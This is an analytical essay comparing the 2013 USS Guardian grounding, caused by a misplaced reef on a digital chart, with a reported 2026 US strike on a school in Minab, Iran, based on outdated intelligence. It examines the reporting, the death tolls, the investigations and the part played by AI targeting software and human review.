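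The Guardian was sailing from Subic Bay in the Philippines to Indonesia and Timor-Leste when it ran aground on Tubbataha Reef on 17 January 2013. The reef is a World Heritage Site about 80 miles east-southeast of the island of Palawan. The Navy had to take the ship apart on the reef to remove it. The United States later paid the Philippines $1.96 million in damages, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Pays the Philippines Nearly $2 Million in Damages Over USS Guardian Grounding*.

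Two digital charts covered the area. The general chart, meant for the open ocean, showed the reef in almost exactly the right place. The more detailed coastal chart put it 7.7 nautical miles (about 14 kilometres) too far to the east-southeast. Both came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the successor to the agency that made the military's maps of Belgrade.

The error came from an attempt to improve the charts. Before 2008 they had included "phantom islands", and users asked the agency to remove them. NGA updated the charts with commercial images based on Landsat satellite data. One image was tagged with the wrong location, so everything the mapmakers drew from it, including the reef, was misplaced. Captain Raymond Chartier, who ran NGA's maritime safety office, dated this step to 2009 and said that nobody had compared the result with the agency's other products (Chartier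 (2013), in *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead*). A comparison would have revealed the problem, because the agency's paper chart still showed the reef correctly. The coastal chart was not a stale record under the usual definition, since the reef had not moved and an update had made the chart wrong.

In 2011 NGA received survey data with the reef's true position. Staff corrected the general chart but not the coastal one, so for about two years one part of the agency's digital chart showed the reef correctly and another showed it in the wrong place. Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy Minesweeper* (2013) describes letters in which Letitia Long, the agency's director, attributed this to human error and a failure to follow established procedure. The agency warned ships about the coastal chart the day after the grounding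 and posted a corrected version within a week.

NGA then looked for similar errors in charts covering more than 116 million square nautical miles of ocean. It found problems that mattered for navigation in only 7 of 3,731 chart files. One covered Tubbataha and the other six covered southern Chile, where the coastline was up to 7,000 metres out of place. The agency concluded that Tubbataha was "an exception, not a systemic problem" (text in the comments of Robles, 2013, *US Navy ship Guardian aground on Tubbataha reefs*). That conclusion is fair for misplaced satellite images, but the review concentrated on charts made with such images, so it was less suited to finding other corrections that staff had entered in one place and forgotten in another.

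Comparing the paper and digital charts would have exposed the error at Tubbataha but not the one in Chile, which appeared on both.

NGA was developing a database that would store each feature only once, but this planned improvement has a similar limitation. It would have prevented the partial correction of 2011. However, if its single entry for the reef had been wrong, both digital charts would have misplaced the reef in the same way. The captain would have seen no disagreement between them, and only a source outside the database, such as a lighthouse, could have warned him.

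Military Times' *Report minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013) summarises the Navy investigators' findings about Lieutenant Commander Mark Rice, the commanding officer of the USS Guardian. Rice knew that the general chart showed the planned route running directly over a reef. He accepted the route because the coastal chart showed it passing a few miles clear of the reef, and neither he nor his navigation team tried to find out why the charts differed.

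His preference is understandable, since a detailed chart is normally the better guide near a reef, but it doesn't explain why two charts of the same reef disagreed by several miles. The two possible mistakes also had very unequal consequences. If Rice had wrongly believed the general chart, he would have made an unnecessary detour. At ten knots, an extra 7.7 nautical miles takes about 46 minutes. He could also have planned a route that avoided both positions without deciding which was right.

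Before sailing, the crew could easily have looked up the position of Tubbataha's lighthouse in the official list of lighthouses and seen which chart agreed. The lighthouse has a white light that flashes every five seconds and is visible for 15 nautical miles. As the ship approached, people on the bridge reported flashes from a lighthouse, but the crew continued to rely on GPS and the electronic charts.

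GPS probably made the faulty chart more convincing. It gave the crew the ship's position accurately but no information about where the reef was. Each new position appeared safely away from the reef on the same faulty chart, so checking the ship's position repeatedly would not have revealed the chart's error.

Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed a "lack of leadership" for the watch team's disregard of visual cues, electronic cues and alarms (U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013)). The Navy removed Rice and three others from their duties. According to Nextgov, the watch team did not report any alarms, but this does not necessarily contradict Haney, because people who ignore an alarm may also fail to report it. Most of the blame seems to belong to the crew, who had several ways to discover the error. But they would not have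 had to choose between two positions if NGA had finished its correction in 2011.

Rex Robles, a retired commodore in the Philippine Navy, called the US Navy's investigation report superficial and incomplete because it lacked true copies of essential navigational documents. He also thought it specious to bring up faulty digital maps, because he believed they could be wrong by only a few hundred feet. Chartier's figures contradict this, since a satellite image with the wrong location attached can displace a reef by miles. Robles's complaint that the Philippines had given up its right to investigate is harder to dismiss, because that left the US Navy and the US mapping agency to explain an accident in which both had made mistakes.

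Their accounts at least agree on the most important decision. Rice had a correct chart and an incorrect one, knew that they differed, and navigated by the incorrect one without finding out why.

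## Minab, 2026: a school still listed as part of a naval base

Rice knew that his two charts disagreed. The commanders who approved the opening strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly knew, less specifically, that much of the intelligence behind their targets was old. One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

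The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so almost everything known about how the American side made the mistake comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence outsiders can examine is mainly satellite images, video, lists of the dead, letters from senators and a few public statements.

### The building and its record

*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, compares satellite images of the school building. In 2013 the building was in the same compound as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's paramilitary force. By 2016 the building had its own entrance, and a fence separated it from the base. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

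The New York Times (2026) found other changes in the imagery. Watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, reports that Reuters saw the coloured walls in images from as early as 2018. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

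The target record did not reflect any of this. People familiar with the military's preliminary findings told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent the building to Central Command with a code labelling it a military target. Officers at Central Command then produced coordinates from the outdated data. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Low priority was also why databases still had the Chinese embassy's old address when US aircraft bombed the embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

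Early accounts disagreed about what kind of military site the entry described. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, calls it a naval facility. One of the Washington Post's sources said the building was an approved target identified as a factory (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An Iranian news agency mentioned a workshop for furniture and household appliances on the school's large site, which might explain the factory label, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

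Another source told the Post that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether planners had confused the school with the depot. If they had, the error was choosing the wrong building rather than relying on a stale record. Later reports mostly support the stale-record explanation. According to SOFX, military sources told NBC that the missile "did not go off target" and that old intelligence had shown the school as a military site.

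### The 2019 note

According to The Decoder, a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. A US official similarly told AP (2026) that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The official said that this discovery did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know about the school.

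The two accounts agree on the date and on how the information got lost. They differ on whether the analyst noted only that the site had changed or recorded that it was a school. If the note only described changes, someone else would still have had to find out what they meant. Both accounts rest on anonymous officials who may have been describing the same internal inquiry, so the second does not necessarily confirm the first.

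Senator Tim Kaine repeats the story in a signed letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, but he relies on "public reporting" for the 2019 warning and adds no evidence of his own (Kaine (2026)). He rightly asks how an analyst formally reports a concern about a target and who must then review it. The 2019 analyst was apparently writing about this site specifically, whereas the report with the embassy's correct address in the Belgrade case was mainly about another subject and so was easy to overlook.

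In March, before the note became public, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that US officials failed to recognise "subtle changes" in the imagery. It added that analysts had missed public information about the school or had failed to add it to the targeting database. The failure to add it to the database now looks closest to the truth. New entrances and a painted sports field also seem more noticeable than "subtle" suggests.

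The Los Angeles Times reported that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. It is not publicly known what they compared it with. If they used the existing entry, the reviews were circular, and repeating them added no assurance. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated", but validation in the strict sense does not test the intelligence, so officers could correctly approve an attack on a naval facility every year without checking whether it was still there.

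The imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times as cited by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up and a year after the coloured walls became visible. It should already have shown a separate building with its own entrance, and an analyst reportedly noticed the changes that year, so the imagery's age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Perhaps later reviewers didn't look at the pictures closely, or perhaps, like the reviewers in Belgrade, they looked for anything that ruled out a military building and found nothing decisive.

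### The warnings that the intelligence was old

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings before the war. According to Common Dreams, three sources said messages had told senior officers that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed new vetting. The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* that analysts could not update all of the intelligence before the strikes began.

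The commanders went ahead despite the warnings. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency", saying the commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly at the start of the war (Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026)). Nine days later, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* added that the warnings had appeared in "critical databases". It also cited the same sources as saying that the decision to bypass the warnings had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

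Until then, Minab had looked much like Belgrade, with an old entry that everyone trusted, and better database maintenance had seemed the obvious remedy. But the reviewers in 1999 had no warning that the embassy's address was out of date, whereas the commanders in 2026 apparently knew that their information was old, though they did not know which entries were wrong. If CNN's sources are right, the staff or software responsible for flagging old intelligence had flagged it, and the failure came when commanders decided how to respond. More accurate flags would not have helped much if commanders were free to strike flagged targets without a new check.

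A reasonable person might discount such a warning because most old entries are still accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a list contains 500 old entries and that one in 50 of the sites has changed its use. The other 490 entries still describe their sites accurately, so an officer looking at any one entry can assume it is 98 percent likely to be right. But a commander who approves the whole list should expect to attack ten places that are not what their files describe. The commanders were approving a whole list, so the small risk on each target should not have reassured them.

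The number of targets also made vetting difficult in practice. Planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks, according to the Washington Post as cited by The Independent, and some of the intelligence on each target was several years old. If "hundreds" meant 400, vetting them in consecutive batches of 20 would take 200 working days at the standard pace, or 40 days under the 48-hour procedure for urgent requests. Agencies could work on several batches at once, but they would still have needed a good deal of notice.

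Still, commanders had options between vetting every target and striking them all. They could have attacked the recently checked ones first, and any target past its command's age limit should have come off the list anyway. Unlike a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone by tomorrow, a building will still be there next week. Surprise matters a lot on the first day of a war, and a naval base close to the Strait of Hormuz could have threatened ships. Those are reasons to strike the base's boats and weapons early, but much weaker reasons to strike an outlying building whose current use nobody had confirmed.

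It is unclear whether a warning was attached to the school's own entry or the warnings concerned Iranian targets in general. A warning on the entry itself would make the commanders' decision harder to defend. A US official who gave Cohen a more sympathetic account of the investigation said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This is compatible with the report about the warnings. The commanders' decision mattered because an error from years earlier was still in the database.

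### Other chances to catch the error

The New York Times reported that intelligence officers are expected to update older DIA data with imagery or other information from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officers at Central Command are also responsible for checking what the agencies send them, although they sometimes don't in the first days of a war. In March, investigators did not yet know how the outdated data had reached Central Command or whether DIA had newer data.

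Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether the command asked the intelligence agencies to vet them, according to The Decoder. If it didn't, it skipped the step most likely to bring in outside information. If it did, several agencies had a chance to object and the analyst's note still did not surface, which would suggest that more vetting of the same kind is not enough.

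Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that its staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. He said Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on updating the list. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The dates do not fully support that claim, since the record had been wrong for years before Hegseth took office. The cuts may have removed one of the last opportunities to list the school as a protected site, but nobody has shown that the office would have reviewed the Minab site in time.

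### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began hitting Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that schools across the country were closing. One mother said the school called her at 11.08. Her husband arrived at 11.20, just as the missile struck, and died with their daughter.

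Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, put the first explosion at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Airwars concludes that at least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Iran's education ministry and the Los Angeles Times counted three strikes, but AP could not verify the number. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal and a teacher took a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

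The school was one of several buildings hit. AP analyzed satellite images and found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, while Reuters counted at least six besides the school.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. A Minab resident told AP that doctors at the local hospital estimated on the first evening that they had at least 108 bodies and thought this was probably an undercount. State media reported about 150 deaths the next day and soon raised the figure to 168. Among other reports from March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave at least 165 deaths, and the New York Times gave at least 175, citing Iranian officials.

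Some of the highest death tolls may come from a misunderstanding, because the number 168 seems to have circulated both as a total and as a count of children. Cohen and colleagues reported that state media had counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. AP gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed.

On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the official total from 168 to 156. His count consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports described the building as a girls' school. The boys studied on the ground floor and the girls on the floor above.

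Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. AP reports that Airwars's upper estimate is 168 dead, with between 95 and 111 people injured. Airwars adds a name from a government list to its minimum only after finding a separate source for that person. This rule earlier kept its minimum at 152, below the prosecutor's total. The two counts are now almost the same, and because Airwars looked for its own evidence of each death, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among newspapers repeating state media. The best available estimate is about 157 dead.

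The dead were hard to count. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 percent of the bodies could not at first be identified, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Investigators never identified any remains of one seven-year-old, Makan Nasiri. The school reportedly had 264 pupils, but enrolment records were of limited help because parents were already taking children home. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had telephoned parents herself, and 14 of her 22 pupils left in time, but she and the other eight died.

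Iran had also shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders could not check the early figures. Its government stood to benefit from a high number and used the deaths for propaganda, as Amnesty International noted. However, Iran's own prosecutor reduced the toll, which makes deliberate inflation of the later count less likely. The old figure was still used as a symbol two months after that revision, when Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup with "#168" pins on their jackets.

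### American denials and the evidence of responsibility

Hegseth and other officials mostly declined to say who had hit the school, but President Trump blamed Iran. "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran," he told reporters a week after the strike. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a reprint from the Guardian, traces this belief to unverified intelligence. Two days later Trump said he didn't know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's findings.

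He has changed position several times since. In June he said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty" (Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*). Later that month he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible. But he also suggested, without giving evidence, that pictures of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

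The evidence against Iranian responsibility is strong. A video from the Iranian news agency Mehr shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. The New York Times, CNN and the investigative group Bellingcat each worked out where the video was filmed or otherwise verified it. The United States is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks. Two sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area.

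The physical evidence from the school is weaker. PolitiFact notes that fragments photographed in front of the ruins carried a US Defense Department code, but CNN could not confirm whether they came from the school, the base or somewhere else. The video shows a strike on the base, not the school. A different missile could have hit the school at about the same time, but that would require a second attacker to have hit one building precisely during an American attack on the buildings next to it. The military's first reviews, completed within a week, also indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's anonymous sources.

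### Whether the strike was deliberate

Some Iranian accounts hold that the Americans attacked the school on purpose. One source quoted by Airwars says that the second missile "targeted students who had survived the first missile". Several facts could be cited in support of this view. The missiles hit the building accurately, satellite images had shown a separate site with play areas for years, and an American analyst had reportedly noticed the change. According to AP, the school also belonged to a group of more than 30 set up for children of families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Those ties could be cited as a motive, although local children attended the school too.

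None of this shows that the people who chose the target knew it was a school. An accurate hit shows that they meant to hit the building, but they would also have meant to hit it if they thought it belonged to the navy. The interval between the explosions also counts against the claim about survivors. If Zakeri's estimate is right, the second missile was already close to Minab when the first exploded, so nobody would have had time to watch children gather in the prayer room and then aim at them. Planners commonly assign more than one missile to a large building.

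The strikes on the other buildings are better evidence. American missiles hit several parts of the base on the same morning, and the school had once been part of that base. One would expect this if planners were working through an old list of the compound's buildings, which a deliberate attack on children would not require.

In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the old entry in place "went beyond mere negligence", a position between accident and intent. The State Department disputed the report's credibility. Crust News, a small site hostile to the Trump administration, quotes the mission's findings in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

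The mission's wording fits the report of bypassed warnings better than a plot. A commander who knows that many entries are old and approves them anyway risks other people's lives, even if he never suspects that one of the buildings is a school. A deliberate attack on a known school is unlikely on the public evidence. As with Belgrade, though, the government that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence about what its officers knew, and this time no congressional staff have described reading the original targeting documents.

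### The unpublished investigation

The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. Analysts finished both within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered it by early July, and that skipping it after such a prominent strike was unprecedented.

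In March Hegseth announced a separate command investigation under a general from outside Central Command (WFMD). A US official told CNN that this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators needed to be independent of every agency that might have played a part in the strike. That reasoning has some merit, since DIA had supplied the faulty target data and would have been judging its own record. But one of the other sources said both reviews could have gone ahead together. DIA's analysts could have provided evidence about the imagery while the general decided who was at fault.

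The same sources gave a less flattering reason for the decision: senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, a DIA assessment of this type had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources also said Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers. If that is true, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

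The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress and the US official who spoke to CNN. The official said the delay since then was because the causes needed further investigation. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In late June Hegseth said the findings would come out "when the appropriate time is right". By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

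Congress has tried to force publication. A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submits several overdue reports, including this one (WOKV's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote on 13 July to demand the full investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July (Office of Senator Schiff (2026)). Their letter refers to the "reported submission" in April, so it does not independently confirm that date. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

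On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, retelling the story, says the report had been almost finished for months and that the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and too much reliance on AI. In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot see why the investigators apparently reached a different view.

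## The part played by AI and human review at Minab

In March 2026, officials told reporters that new technology had probably not caused the mistake at Minab. By September, investigators reportedly considered overreliance on AI one of the causes. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a program can pass on a false label it did not create, and people may trust the label more when it reaches them through the program.

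### What the Maven Smart System does

The program is the Maven Smart System, US military software that combines intelligence data and supports target selection. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, pieces together how the software works from public demonstrations, company documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

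The system first gathers data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since. These can include drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to collect this data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

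Maven's computer-vision models search incoming images and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's map. Analysts are supposed to confirm or reject these labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Semafor reports that Maven can also suggest targets.

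A language model lets users question all this material in ordinary English. It can summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections and propose courses of action. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

At the time of the strike, the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute over the company's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had given federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

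In the demonstrations, a person confirms what the target is and orders the attack, and software can do much of the rest. Palantir's representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that once an operator approves a target, the system can link the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Nobody has reported that American forces used this arrangement at Minab.

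### Finding an object and looking up a site

Suppose a model labels a lorry in a new drone image as a missile launcher. The image is fresh evidence about the lorry, so an analyst who looks at it has a real chance of seeing that the lorry is a milk tanker. Central Command has used Maven in this way. Airwars recounts that after earlier American strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, but no public information links it to a mistaken detection.

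The military does not need to detect a naval base that has stood in the same place for decades. It already has a target record with coordinates and a label. Software only has to look up the record and put it on the map, so neither a person nor a model has to examine the building.

Semafor's sources counted the Minab compound among these fixed sites. They said it had probably been on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. The false label therefore almost certainly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's old data rather than from a vision model mistaking a playground for a naval yard. But this does not explain how the building got from a database of possible targets onto the target list for the first day of the war.

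### What "overreliance" meant

Bloomberg reported in September on the unpublished inquiry, citing officials involved in it. The most careful summary is EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists similar causes: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

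*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, gives a fuller account. Its headline mentions only AI, but the article describes AI as one of three failures. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not.

If that is right, these people thought the machine had checked the file, and were not deferring to its assessment of the building. Some people in 2026 seem to have assumed that the software would make another check, whereas everyone involved in the 1999 Belgrade strike assumed that another person would.

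Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable, since DIA is responsible for the target database. But someone who sees well over a hundred sources on one map could easily assume that the software has compared them with one another.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan presents this as a fix for the gap that the investigators described. The change suggests that the version in use in February lacked these functions, and that anyone who expected a warning from it had misunderstood the tool. It does not show that Palantir had promised such a check earlier, because companies often add safeguards after an accident regardless of who was to blame.

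Officials told the New York Times in March that investigators had looked at whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, but that a common human error was more likely. They spoke less than two weeks after the strike. The later findings do not necessarily contradict them, because trusting a list too much is also a human error. The sources for both accounts were anonymous and may have had their own reasons for speaking. In March the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme, which gave officials a motive to defend it. By September, the sources may have been more comfortable blaming the software than the commanders.

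Maven's recommendations reportedly included the school, which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. A program that takes its labels from an outdated record will reproduce the outdated labels.

The missiles might well have hit the school without Maven, because the record would still have been wrong and planners attacking the rest of the compound would have had the same reason to include this building. The CIA and the military bombed an embassy in 1999 without using AI. Maven most plausibly contributed by moving the old entry onto an attack list quickly and making it look as though the entry had already been checked.

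### What is still unknown about the software

Nobody has established whether a language model handled this target. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, leaves open whether AI was used in misidentifying the school. A model could have summarised the file on the compound without choosing the target. If the documents described a naval facility, an accurate summary would have repeated that error.

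The word "recommended" is also vague. An algorithm may have scored thousands of sites and put the school near the top. Or people may have loaded an existing target list, and the software only sorted it and matched each entry with a weapon. The software would have had a much larger role in the first case. It is unclear whether the staff who trusted Maven too much were the ones who dealt with the school.

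More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the status of the investigation and a release date by the 26th. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly answered either question. Its AI office, which took over Maven in the spring, has since changed its name, and outside experts are asking it to publish as much as it used to (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

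### What a reviewer could have seen

According to Semafor, people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the reviewers saw.

The reviewers may have seen only the coordinates and the old classification. If so, they could have confirmed that the target was on the list, that the coordinates matched the entry, and that forces were allowed to attack a Revolutionary Guard facility. These checks would have given the same results whether the building held sailors or schoolchildren, so approval would have added no information about who was inside, however careful or senior the reviewer was.

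The reviewers may also have seen a satellite image. Semafor's sources said that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. This underestimates how much a reviewer could learn from one good recent image, since pink and blue walls are noticeable without an earlier picture. Still, a reviewer who has just read that the building belongs to a base might assume that a sports field there is for the sailors.

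If several sources took the old label from the same target database, their agreement could have made the label more convincing. The number of Maven's sources that depend on that database is not public.

A warning that the intelligence was old would have been more useful. The New Arab reports that CNN's sources described repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but nobody has said whether Maven displayed them. If it did, reviewers had a reason to look beyond the entry; otherwise, the combined map gave them less information than the databases behind it.

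David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right. The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered the attack. Whether a human made the decision matters for accountability, but a human decision is poor evidence that anybody checked the target's classification, because a person can approve a strike without checking it.

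### The effect of pace

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, compared with a little over 900 that NATO attacked in its 78-day campaign against Yugoslavia. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

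CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The comparison is hard to check because counts of targets, strikes and bombs are not interchangeable. The 2,000 strikes a night in the Gulf War, for example, may have hit far fewer than 2,000 targets.

Erfan says that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would not give the time anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel, staff had prepared some of the targets long before, and the figure counts attacks rather than reviews.

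Assembling target lists faster does not speed up the checks on them. If staff can assemble a list in minutes but the intelligence agencies still need days to vet each batch, strikes must either wait or go ahead on unvetted targets. Cukor's figures suggest a better use for the saved time, since analysts who no longer spend 97 percent of their time gathering data could examine each site more closely. But if the number of targets did rise tenfold, much of the saved time probably went into striking more of them.

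More targets also mean more mistakes, even if nobody becomes less careful. If analysts misidentified one target in 900, the rate implied by the known cases from 1999, a list of 13,000 would include about 14 such errors. The plausible range is wide, from fewer than one to about 80. Even so, a process that seemed very reliable in a small campaign could produce several disasters in a large one.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. It cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. The passage CSIS quotes does not include a rate of wrong targets. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might happen to know a building. In 1999, the only known doubt about the Belgrade target came from an officer who heard of it by chance.

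Many users are also new to the system. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, so about half started using it during a year of war, when they had little time to learn what the software does not check.

The Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy, ended by the Trump administration in 2025, that called for real-time maps of where civilians were. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and none of the Pentagon's specialists assessed the Minab site. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also developed an AI assistant to speed up work. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day,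 but they could have examined many fixed sites in the months before the war.

### Could software have found the school?

Semafor makes a good case that more AI, used differently, could have prevented the strike. The school was easy to find. It had a website and had been visible online for years, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters article reprinted by The Business Standard. Dozens of online photographs showed the children and their activities, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images taken over 25 years. A program could run checks like these on every fixed target on a list far faster than human analysts could.

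The military already had software that compares images of a site pixel by pixel to find changes. Semafor's sources said reviewers commonly requested this comparison after noticing something odd. This practice defeats much of the software's purpose, because a reviewer has to suspect a change before using the software to detect it. Running the comparison on every fixed target would have removed that requirement. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

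Searching for schools and clinics around every aimpoint does not require knowing in hindsight which entry is wrong, although the journalists who found the website did know which building to look up. False alarms are a more serious problem. Some online listings have the wrong location, some bases really do have a school next door, and Iran could invent a school to protect a missile store. Somebody has to resolve each alert, and there was little time to do so on the eve of the war. Senior commanders had also reportedly bypassed general warnings about old intelligence, although a specific warning that there was a school at the address would have been harder to ignore.

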